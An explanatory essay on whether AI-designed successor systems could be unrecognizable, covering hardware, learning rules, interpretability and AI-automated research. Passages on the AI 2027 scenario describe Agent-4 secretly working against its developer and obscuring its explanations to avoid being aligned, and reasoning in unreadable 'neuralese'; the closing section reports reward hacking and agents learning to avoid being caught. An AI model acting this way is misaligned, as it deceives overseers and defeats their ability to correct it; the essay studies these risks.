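# What it would mean for a successor AI design to be unrecognizable

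## What is being claimed when a future AI is called unrecognizable?

AI systems now do part of the work of building new AI systems. Many people in the field expect their share to grow until an AI designs its own successor, meaning an AI system designed wholly or largely by earlier ones. Some also predict that nobody today would recognize the successor's design. This matters for alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, because researchers developed the present alignment methods on one kind of system and cannot assume those methods will work on another.

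"Unrecognizable" can mean at least four things. The successor might run on a new kind of hardware, learn by a new rule, or have its parts arranged in a new way. It might also be a familiar kind of system whose inner workings nobody can explain. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what current systems consist of.

### The layers of a present AI system

The lowest layer is the physical hardware, called the substrate. Large models run in data centers with many thousands of chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. The hardware determines how fast this arithmetic runs and how much it costs.

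The chips run a neural network, which is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its architecture is the plan of its parts and of how information flows between them. Engineers fix this plan before training starts. All current frontier models use an architecture called the transformer, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it, partly using what the network has already computed for earlier tokens. The network then uses the final list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

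An untrained network produces nonsense. It becomes useful through a learning algorithm, the rule by which a system changes itself in response to data or reward. Present models learn by gradient descent. The network makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error, calculates which direction to move each adjustable number to reduce that error, and moves the number a tiny step that way. This process repeats an enormous number of times.

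Gradient descent also needs material to learn from and an objective, which is a score to improve. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across roughly an internet's worth of text. Next they train it to follow instructions. Then they use reinforcement learning, rewarding its successful attempts at tasks such as coding problems.

Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, but the network computes temporary numbers, called activations, for each input. Ordinary software around the network feeds it text, connects it to tools, stores its notes and runs many copies side by side. Present systems usually work through a hard problem by writing out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it.

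People design the chips, the architecture, the learning algorithm, the training tasks and the surrounding software, but not the weights. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its weights and activations, and has so far accounted for only parts of the weights.

### How much AI research AI already does

People who expect AI to build its own successors are mostly extrapolating from work that AI has already taken over. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the codebase of Anthropic, its developer. Anthropic also has each new model speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. In another trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether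 a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People are still better at choosing what to work on. Anthropic thinks the trend points to an AI that can design its successor unaided, but says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

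The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and it tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning behind the 80%.

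A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this through; she is at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and only the software side has sped up, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software progress in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, progress goes as the square root of their product:

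progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With compute growing no faster than before, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

All of this concerns speed, and scores can climb twice as fast while every new model remains a transformer trained by gradient descent. So far, that is what has happened. Anthropic observes that ideas as big as the transformer arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the sort of work Claude does well. Anthropic mentions a replacement for the transformer as something researchers might need if the present trend stalls. There is therefore much stronger evidence that AI will build successors than that they will be strange.

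### Agent-4 and Agent-5

Only fiction gives a detailed picture of a strange successor. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how an invented company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and, in one of two endings, loses control of the resulting AI. They intended the story as an accurate forecast, call it their best guess, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

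In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and knew that many of the details were individually unlikely. He gave the particular goals that the AIs develop perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that the pace METR measured is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. This supports the scenario's dates somewhat, but not its engineering. The scenario is useful because its details are specific enough to sort, but it is not evidence that a system like Agent-5 will exist.

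In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-3 is the first of OpenBrain's models to reason in "neuralese". In a current transformer, a result from an upper layer can return to a lower layer only as a chosen token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as a single number inside the network. Agent-3 instead passes back the whole list of several thousand numbers, which potentially holds over 1,000 times more information and which nobody can read as text. According to AI 2027, no leading company was known to do this in its best models in 2025, and the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English.

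Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and gets much more training, with new learning algorithms. Its internal language becomes as alien to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, which the scenario describes as "arguably a completely new paradigm, though neural networks will still be involved". In the race ending, where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company, Agent-4 learns how its own circuits function and untangles them. The resulting Agent-5 is part neural network and part conventional program, with much of its weights rewritten as code that is readable but very long and arcane. Two years later, the American and Chinese AIs jointly design their replacement, Consensus-1, and its hardware.

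| In *AI 2027* | What is new | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 reasons in lists of numbers instead of text | Architecture | A neural network, trained with improved versions of known methods |
| Agent-4 learns more from less data | Learning algorithm | Agent-3's architecture and early training |
| Agent-3 cannot follow Agent-4's internal language | Opacity | The same architecture |
| Agent-5 is "arguably" a new paradigm | Architecture | Neural networks in some role |
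| Much of Agent-5's weights become code | Architecture, with less opacity for Agent-4 | Some neural network, and the content of Agent-4's circuits |
| Consensus-1 gets hardware of its own | Substrate | Not specified |

Any of these changes can occur without the others. In the story, OpenBrain runs Agent-3 on specialized hardware to make it faster, and it is still Agent-3. Agent-4 has the same architecture as Agent-3 and differs mostly in how it learned. A new architecture can also make a model either harder or easier to read. Passing numbers back down the network made Agent-3 harder to read than the model before it, while turning weights into code made Agent-5 easier to read, at least for the AI that did the rewriting. So someone who knows only that a successor has a new architecture can't yet tell whether anyone can understand it. Still, one design decision can cause more than one of these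 changes. A designer who lets a model stop reasoning in text changes its architecture and also makes it more opaque.

*AI 2027* uses the word "unrecognizable" to describe Agent-4's character. Training distorts the helpful, harmless and honest persona that OpenBrain gave the model until little of it remains. This is a fifth use of the word, and it refers to the system's aims rather than its general design, which OpenBrain knows well.

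### Unrecognizable to whom?

People recognize a system when they can place it in a known class and apply what they know about that class to it. A mechanic who opens the hood of an unfamiliar car and finds a diesel engine knows roughly where to look for the fault. An engineer who learns that a new model is a transformer knows, before running it, that it handles text as tokens, that its abilities are stored in a file of weights that someone could copy or steal, and that she can record its activations layer by layer. Recognition gives researchers a reason to expect transfer, which means that a method or finding from one kind of system holds for another.

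Agent-5 may not be a transformer but still be, at least in part, a neural network. In that case, an engineer could still expect to find weights and activations, but not tokens or a familiar stack of layers. So "arguably a completely new paradigm" leaves open how much of researchers' existing knowledge would transfer. A system is unfamiliar if it belongs to no class researchers know, and opaque if nobody can explain its workings in detail. Today's transformers are opaque without being unfamiliar, since specialists recognize the architecture but can't say what most of the weights are for.

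The claim also has to specify who finds the AI unrecognizable. In the race ending, Agent-4 understands Agent-5 because it built it. The weaker AIs that monitor the project can read most of Agent-4's research and understand some of it. The human staff depend on Agent-4's explanations, which it deliberately makes more confusing than necessary because a clear account might help people align it. These observers therefore understand the same design to different degrees, and part of the difference comes from Agent-4's deceit rather than the design itself.

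Time for study matters just as much. Agent-4 starts out with hardly more insight into its own circuits than people have. It comes to understand them with 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, which multiplies out to about 1.5 million researcher-years in a month. This work makes the circuits readable without changing them. Familiarity also depends on time. A researcher who had followed each step from Agent-3 to Agent-5 might find the last step small, while a colleague from 2025 who saw only Agent-5 would not know where to begin studying it.

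A complete claim that an AI is unrecognizable specifies which layer of its design is new or obscure, who or what is trying to understand it, and how much time and help they have. "Agent-5 is unrecognizable" leaves out all three. A complete version would be "OpenBrain's human researchers, after a month with the code and with only Agent-4's explanations to guide them, could not work out what Agent-5 is built to do", which is specific enough for someone to argue that it is false.

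## Would new hardware make an AI unrecognizable?

An engineer from 2025 might not recognize the hardware that AIs design for Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, but she could still recognize the AI running on it if the hardware performed calculations she knew. Whether the hardware would perform those calculations depends on how closely a calculation is tied to the material that performs it.

### Levels of description

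In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, and addition is right because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level is how the machine represents numbers and which steps it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction toy, which played tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method.

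In a language model, the top level is the task of predicting text or answering questions well. The middle level is the architecture with its trained weights, and the bottom level is the chip. Interpretability researchers work at the middle level, since they can study weights and activations without knowing which chip produced them. Their work would still apply if new hardware changed only the bottom level. But Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely", because a procedure may suit one material better than another. A brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as nerve cells, since biological wiring is easy to add and grows in three dimensions. A conventional chip has about as many connections as logic gates, and often does better working one step at a time. New hardware may therefore lead a designer to choose a new procedure too.

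In philosophy, multiple realizability is the idea that one function can run on many different materials. Hilary Putnam used it in 1967 to argue against the view that each mental state is a type of brain state. He argued that mammals, reptiles and mollusks can all be hungry but are unlikely to share a brain state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this to a software "copy" command, which runs on many machines that have no single physical process in common.

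Polger and Shapiro object in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that the evidence for this is much weaker than most philosophers suppose. They count two systems as different realizations of one thing only if one scientific classification groups them together and another separates them. The features that separate them must also help to do the job, and must differ by more than ordinary variation within a kind. Two corkscrews that differ only in handle color fail this test because color does not help to pull a cork. Two that differ only slightly in handle length fail because that difference is ordinary variation.

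*Multiple Realizability and Evidence* argues that many supposed cases in psychology fail the same test, because the two systems either do not have the same psychology or do not differ enough physically. In one experiment, scientists redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but much worse than ordinary ferrets, and the rewired region had developed some of the anatomy of a visual region.

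The objection is about minds, and it has less force against chips, which engineers design to perform the same operations. But it does suggest checking the computation itself when an AI moves to new hardware, because similar behavior is not enough to show that the computation is the same.

### One calculation on different chips

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of one operation, y = Wx. Here x is a list of activations, W is a grid of weights, and y is the list of results. To get each number in y, the machine multiplies the numbers in x by the weights in one row of W and adds up the products. If the rows of W are (2, 1) and (0, 3), and x is (4, 5), then

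y₁ = 2×4 + 1×5 = 13
y₂ = 0×4 + 3×5 = 15

A graphics chip stores these numbers as bits, fetches the weights from memory and does the arithmetic in transistor circuits. Moving the weights takes time and energy, which an analog chip can avoid by making the weights part of the device. A memristor crossbar, for example, is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing. An engineer sets each resistor to represent one weight and applies voltages that represent x. Each resistor passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and currents that meet on a wire add together, so the output currents represent y. An optical chip can do the same with light. The incoming beams represent x, components adjusted to represent W control how the beams interfere, and detectors measure y.

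W, x and y mean the same thing on all three chips, and the network has the same architecture. Speed, energy use and accuracy differ. The analog chips do all the multiplications at once and can use much less energy. But where the graphics chip gives 13 and 15 every time, an analog chip might give 12.9 and 15.2, and something slightly different on the next run. A simple model of its output is

y = (W + E)x + n

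where E stands for errors in the device's settings and n for random noise. Manufacturing flaws and heat leaking between components both contribute to E, so engineers have to calibrate each optical chip against the digital model, according to *Beyond Silicon* (2026). Saving energy tends to make the noise worse. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, note that using less power generally weakens the signal relative to the noise, though developers can train a network to tolerate this.

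As long as E and n stay small, an interpretability researcher could study W on an ordinary computer and expect her findings to hold for the analog chip. Momeni and colleagues call such hardware isomorphic, because each physical operation matches an operation in the mathematics. Engineers can also give up this match, let a physical system transform its input according to its own physics, and adjust its settings until the output is useful. This could be far more efficient for some computations, but there may be no W to study.

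### Mortal computation

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described an extreme form of dependence on hardware that he called mortal computation. In it, a system learns by using the peculiarities of its own hardware, which vary from device to device and which nobody has measured. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes Hinton's conclusion that the learned weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies.

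Suppose the crossbar's resistor for the weight 2 passes 10% less current than it should, and the chip learns in place. Training raises the setting to about 2.22, because 2.22 × 0.9 ≈ 2, and y₁ comes out as 13. If someone copies that setting to a chip without the fault, y₁ becomes 13.9. An inspector who reads 2.22 off the first chip also gets the wrong weight, unless she measures the fault and corrects for it. Hinton's devices would have large unknown variations in how their parts connect and respond, so she could learn little about what a device computes from a list of its settings.

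Kleiner sees two ways to interpret the proposal. A mortal computation may be an ordinary computation whose details outsiders do not know but could discover with enough measurement. Or it may use physical properties in a way that no standard program does. An inspector with only one device and limited time would have trouble telling which kind it was.

Researchers would also lose the ability to make copies. They can run a present model twice from the same starting point, changing one activation the second time to see what difference it makes, and other teams can repeat the experiment on their own copies. A mortal system is tied to its hardware and can't be copied, so nobody can undo an experiment that damages it, and its settings may drift before a second team arrives. It can pass on what it has learned only by having a younger device imitate its outputs, which Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital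 Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls "a slow and painful process". The younger device could also reach the same answers by a different internal route, so inspecting it might not reveal how the original works. On the other hand, a thief could not steal a mortal system as a file, and the system could not copy itself to another data center.

Developers would also give up a major advantage of digital hardware, which is that thousands of identical copies can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and he thinks large digital systems are probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological ones. Agent-4's month of self-study with 300,000 copies would be impossible on mortal hardware. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues instead that human-level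 general AI may require mortal hardware. An evolutionary search once produced a small circuit that exploited the physics of its own chip, but engineering results so far support Hinton's view.

### Physical neural networks so far

In 2024, Momeni and colleagues described research on physical neural networks, which compute at least partly in analog hardware, as a niche field of small laboratory demonstrations. One of the complex systems they cited had 10,000 adjustable parameters, while large language models have billions or more. No training method for such hardware had worked at the scale of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change.

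Experiments are still small. Many use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which ordinary networks passed 99% accuracy in the 1990s. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists two networks that learned in optical hardware and scored 92.19% and 97.2% on MNIST.

Engineers still train most optical networks on a digital computer and then transfer the weights to the chip. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) shows why. The team trained a simulation of its chip for about 4.7 hours on ordinary Nvidia graphics hardware, where it reached 97.45% accuracy. The team then fine-tuned the settings on the chip itself by nudging them at random and measuring whether the error rose or fell. The signal in those measurements was only about 2% as large as the noise, so training from scratch on the chip would have been close to a random walk.

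A network that learns in simulation is not mortal, because its weights exist as a file. An inspector can also study the simulation, but she loses this advantage as more of the learning moves onto the device. *Fully analog end-to-end online training with real-time adaptibility on integrated photonic platform* (2025) demonstrates training without the usual digital computer. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) recommends making a device's disorder, noise and drift part of what the network learns, instead of only correcting for them. Both steps could make the hardware more useful but also tie the weights more closely to one device.

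### What AI agents have designed

People designed the analog hardware described above. AI agents have started by designing parts of ordinary digital chips, and three studies from February, July and September 2026 report how well they did. All three studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the results may understate what agents can invent now. The studies cover chip architectures, not the neural network architectures that AI agents also search for.

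*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to design cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory where a processor keeps data it may need soon, and a replacement policy determines what to discard when the cache fills up. The models wrote candidate policies as code, a simulator scored each one by how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle, and the search built on the best candidates. In 18 days, the search found a policy 0.9% faster than the best human design on a standard set of programs. On traces of Google's workloads, it found a 5.3% improvement in two days.

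Both policies resemble human work. The 18-day policy started from the code of Mockingjay, the leading human design, and added several mechanisms, including a two-bit counter that helps frequently used data stay in the cache longer. The two-day policy also started from Mockingjay, but dropped its main components and ended up close to SHiP, another human design. Gupta and colleagues could explain both policies, but they had penalized long programs to keep the code readable, and they had to switch on the 18-day policy's mechanisms one by one to learn which helped. Another candidate seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, but only because of a flaw in the simulator. The simulator lost data that skipped the cache on its way to memory, which left the simulated memory with less work.

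*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) looked for new ideas across a wider range of problems, giving four AI agents 20 chip-design tasks with three levels of support. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.74 times the baseline performance with repeated feedback from a simulator, and 1.21 times when it had to submit a design without any feedback. Six tasks required the agents to write mechanisms as code, which produced 72 submissions. A design counted as novel if it did more than combine up to three known policies and tune their settings, and only one qualified. That design, a cache policy from GPT-5.5, discarded data almost at random and reached 0.91 times the performance of discarding the least recently used data. The count of one in 72 is rough, because a language model judged the novelty and each agent tried each task only once per level of support.

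An agent could also improve a chip without using any knowledge of chips. Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a graphics chip with 15 adjustable features, such as cache sizes, and asked for the fastest design within a fixed area. One version of the task used the features' real names, while the other called them x₀ to x₁₄ and gave the simulator's measurements no meaningful labels. The possible designs and the scoring were the same in both. Some runs added a critic, a second instance of the model that commented on each round.

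| Features | Critic | Average of each run's best time (μs) | Best time in any run (μs) | Simulations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | No | 718.9 | 709.9 | 58 |
| Named | Yes | 744.2 | 713.8 | 128 |
| Anonymous | Yes | 781.0 | 719.3 | 151 |
| Anonymous | No | 819.9 | 750.1 | 194 |

Nvidia's H200 chip took 750.1 μs in the same simulator. Without a critic, names made the average result 12.3% faster and cut the number of simulations by 70%. The agent with names reasoned about the machine. In one run it shrank the caches to make room for more processors, saw some calculations slow down, and concluded that the caches had mattered after all. The agent without names mostly kept track of which coordinates scored well. When both agents had a critic, however, the best design from the agent without names came within 0.8% of the best from the agent with names. Sharan and colleagues call the findings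 preliminary because they had only five or six runs per condition and the problem has many nearly equal solutions.

An agent can therefore search its way to a good chip design without giving engineers a physical explanation to follow. They could still read the finished design, because it consists of settings for 15 features that people chose in advance. An agent free to choose the materials and the physics would not be limited to such a list, but none of the three teams gave an agent that freedom.

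## Would a new learning algorithm make an AI unrecognizable?

When Microsoft's researchers hid the names of a chip's features from an AI agent, the agent had to work mostly by trial and error. Developers could train a neural network that way too, changing its weights at random and keeping the changes that help, but they hardly ever do because gradient descent needs far fewer attempts. An AI designing its successor might find something better than gradient descent. The successor would then come from a learning process no engineer has seen before, but that wouldn't necessarily make the successor itself look strange.

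### Three ways to change a weight

Gradient descent changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − η × dL/dw

Here L is the loss, a measure of the network's error. The slope dL/dw is how fast the loss rises as w rises, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a network with a single weight, w = 3, which multiplies its input. The input is 2 and the right answer is 10. The network outputs 6, so the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. The slope is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising w would reduce the error. With η = 0.01, one step gives

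w ← 3 − 0.01 × (−16) = 3.16

The output rises to 6.32 and the error falls to about 13.5. Further steps bring w close to 5. In a large model the same calculation covers billions of weights, and backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

Evolutionary search doesn't need a slope, so it works even when there is none to calculate, for example when the thing being improved is a computer program. It might try 2.9, 3.05 and 3.2, measure errors of 17.6, 15.2 and 13.0, keep 3.2 and make new variants of it. But a random nudge to a billion weights reveals very little about which of them should change. The team that fine-tuned an optical chip by random nudges had this problem on a small scale.

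In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right answer. The model tries something and receives a reward, and training makes rewarded choices more likely. A simple version of the rule is

θ ← θ + η × R × d(log p)/dθ

where R is the reward, p is the probability the model gave to the choice it made, and θ is a weight that influences that probability. Suppose a model picks A or B with equal probability, picks A, and earns a reward of 1. If p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and θ starts at 0, the slope is 0.5. With η = 0.1, θ rises to 0.05 and the probability of A rises to about 51.2%. Option B might have earned 100, but nothing in this step reflects that, because the model didn't try it.

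The reward rule is also a gradient step, but it increases reward instead of reducing error. Training code for a model that learns from reward uses much the same arithmetic as code for a model that learns from text. The two differ in what they push the model towards, which matters more for alignment than the arithmetic does.

### A strange process can have an ordinary product

In the one-weight example, gradient descent and evolutionary search both bring the weight close to 5. Someone who saw only the finished weight couldn't tell which method produced it.

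Conversely, the same learning algorithm can produce networks that behave differently. Suppose the network has two inputs and two weights, and is trained only on cases where both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 5. Any two weights that add up to 5 then give the right answer. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount because their slopes are always equal. Starting from (4, 0), it arrives at (4.5, 0.5), and starting from (0, 4), it arrives at (0.5, 4.5). Both trained networks answer every training case correctly, but given the new input (2, 0), one outputs 9 and the other outputs 1.

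Large models have far more freedom than this, and their training data and objectives differ as well as their starting points. Knowing that a successor learned by gradient descent would therefore tell an engineer rather little about what it had learned. So a new learning rule should worry her less than she might expect, at least if she can still examine the weights. She would, however, lose the field's practical experience of how training by gradient descent tends to go wrong.

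### Learning rules that people can write down

Researchers have used machines to search for new learning rules for some years. In 2020 a team at Google published AutoML-Zero, an evolutionary search over small programs. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from the results. The search began with empty programs and filled them with basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent and improved on them with techniques such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over the course of training. The team could read the winning programs and work out what most of the pieces did by removing them and testing the programs again.

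Lion, which Google researchers published in 2023, came from a similar search that started with a standard training method. It combines the current slope g with m, a running average of past slopes:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g
w ← w − η × (sign(c) + λw)
m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The term λw pulls weights gently towards zero, and sign(c) is +1 or −1, so Lion ignores how steep the slope is. In the example above, plain gradient descent would take a step a hundred times larger for a slope of −16 than for −0.16, while Lion's first step would be about the same for both. The search produced a longer program, which the researchers trimmed to these few lines. They could state the rule exactly as soon as they had it, but a good theory came later that year, when other researchers showed that Lion in effect minimizes the loss while keeping every weight within a limit set by λ.

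Language models now write such rules too. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. AlphaEvolve searches for better code in much the same way as ArchAgent did. One algorithm it found, VAD-CFR, is a variant of a known method that tracks how much better each choice would have done and shifts towards the better ones. VAD-CFR discounts that record according to how volatile it is. The mechanism is unintuitive, but it consists of a few changes to an algorithm people already know, and they have the code.

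### A learning rule that is itself a neural network

The learning rule DiscoRL is a neural network, so it can't be written on a page. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained it and published the work in *Nature* in 2025. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues had searched only on toy tasks and found a rule that achieved respectable results on Atari video games. The search for DiscoRL used complex games from the start.

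It involves two networks. The agent plays a game. It outputs a probability for each action, known as its policy, along with lists of predictions. In a reinforcement learning rule designed by people, a prediction has a fixed meaning, such as the total reward still to come. In DiscoRL, some of the agent's predictions begin with no meaning at all. The second network, called the meta-network, takes in a stretch of play, including the agent's outputs and rewards, and puts out targets for the policy and for the predictions. Gradient descent then moves the agent towards those targets by reducing

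loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + auxiliary terms

where π is the policy, y and z are the predictions without a set meaning, the hats mark the meta-network's targets, and D measures how far apart two outputs are.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing from its targets. Many agents train under it at once, each in its own game. The researchers calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards several updates later, and adjust it in the direction that would have raised them. Both the agents and the meta-network are therefore trained by gradient descent. Once the meta-network is trained, the researchers freeze it and use it to train new agents.

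The search for the first rule, Disco57, used 57 Atari games, 128 agents and 1,024 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores for 64 hours. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score on those games as 13.86, higher than all earlier published rules. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale that usually puts random play at 0 and a human player at 1. Disco57 also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search, and placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack. The search for a second rule, Disco103, used a wider set of games and twice as many cores. Disco103 did about as well on Atari and better on the other benchmarks, and reached human level in the survival game Crafter.

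All of these tests are games or similar environments with a short list of possible actions. The rule's advantage also depends on the conditions. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents for 4 million steps, instead of the 200 million used in the original Atari tests, and gave them simple lists of numbers instead of images. He compared Disco103 with DQN, a rule that DeepMind researchers designed by hand and published in 2015. He also used DiscoRL's method to search for another rule, using sixteen artificial games generated from random neural networks.

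| Game | Gaspard's rule before training | Gaspard's rule after training | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Higher is better in every row. With so little practice, the older rule won four of the six games. Only five agents played each game, so some of the gaps, such as the one on Seaquest, could easily be due to chance. Gaspard's own rule lost to DQN in every game in the table, but it improved on its untrained version in all 26 games he tried, including his artificial ones. He works independently, and the search took about 616 hours of GPU time. Finding a learning rule by machine therefore no longer takes a large laboratory, although finding a very good one still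 might.

### What people could explain about DiscoRL

Oh and colleagues found that the undefined predictions had come to anticipate large rewards and how uncertain the agent's policy was about to become. The rule had also developed bootstrapping, the use of later predictions to improve earlier ones. People invented bootstrapping decades ago, and it is central to hand-designed reinforcement learning. The analysis covers some of the information in the predictions, but nobody has a full account of what each one represents.

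The analysis also concerned Disco57, while Disco103's update machinery was still an uninspected black box in September 2026, according to *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026). Luo studied one part of it, an internal memory that carries over from one update of the agent to the next and whose purpose was unknown. Luo trained agents on Catch, a simple game in which the player catches a falling object, and multiplied all the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. With the memory working, agents learned well across the whole range. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only for factors from 1 to 1,000. The memory apparently helps Disco103 handle very small rewards.

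Luo then moved memories between training runs. A new agent learning from tiny rewards scored 0.53 out of 1 when it started with a memory from a run with huge rewards and that memory could keep changing. When Luo kept restoring the old memory, the score fell to 0.02. Agents that started with a memory from a run with the right reward scale scored about 0.9 whether or not Luo kept restoring it.

After Luo swapped the game's controls, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared once both methods stored the same amount of past experience to learn from.

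Other researchers have mainly ruled out explanations for Disco103's behavior. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed rule for several agents learning together, and found that the two responded differently when an agent's partners were also learning. Tuning the settings over 432 runs barely changed Disco103's results, so badly chosen defaults don't explain its behavior. The study concludes that the behavior is intrinsic to the rule, but it only eliminated a handful of alternatives and did not identify a mechanism.

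DiscoRL is thus opaque in a way that Lion is not, but it is still largely familiar. People designed the agent's architecture, the form of the loss and the search method, and the agents are ordinary neural networks that learn by gradient descent. Researchers could study what an agent had learned with the same tools they use on other networks. If a successor learned by a rule like this, they would have to explain two trained networks, the successor and its learning rule, instead of one.

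### Where competence comes from

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, worries about a change that would be easier to recognize and, he thinks, much more dangerous. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from the fact that random outputs almost never add up to a skillful plan, so when an AI does something impressive, there must be a reason it produced that output and not another.

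He thinks that for today's language models, the reason is about 99% that a human would have written something similar. A model first learns to predict human text, and when it runs, its predictions become its outputs. The text reflects people's manners and scruples as well as their skills. People who are kind in human writing usually aren't planning a betrayal, so a model that imitates them will usually stay kind too. Later training selects the more helpful behavior from what the model already does. It can't distinguish real kindness from a convincing act, but imitation has already made real kindness much more common than the act.

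Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that works more like a human brain. It would use a new form of reinforcement learning, with one part that chooses actions, another that estimates how much reward they will bring, and a model of the world for planning ahead. It would not be a simulated brain or a product of evolutionary search. Byrnes compares this design to MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2019 that mastered chess, Go and Atari games without human examples. Such an AI would learn about people by watching them, but it would not adopt their motives. Someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and joins it only if she already wants some. Most people also want to fit in and be liked, which Byrnes attributes to innate drives. An AI would lack such drives unless its programmers built them into its reward, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

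Byrnes thinks that without such drives, the AI would pursue reward ruthlessly. A programmer can punish only the misbehavior she detects, so punishment can train an AI to avoid getting caught just as well as it can train one to behave. His evidence comes partly from older reinforcement learning agents, which exploited loopholes. One that played Tetris learned to pause the game forever so that it could never lose. Such examples show that these systems maximize the reward as written, whatever the programmer meant, but they aren't evidence of scheming against people, because the agents were far too simple to do that.

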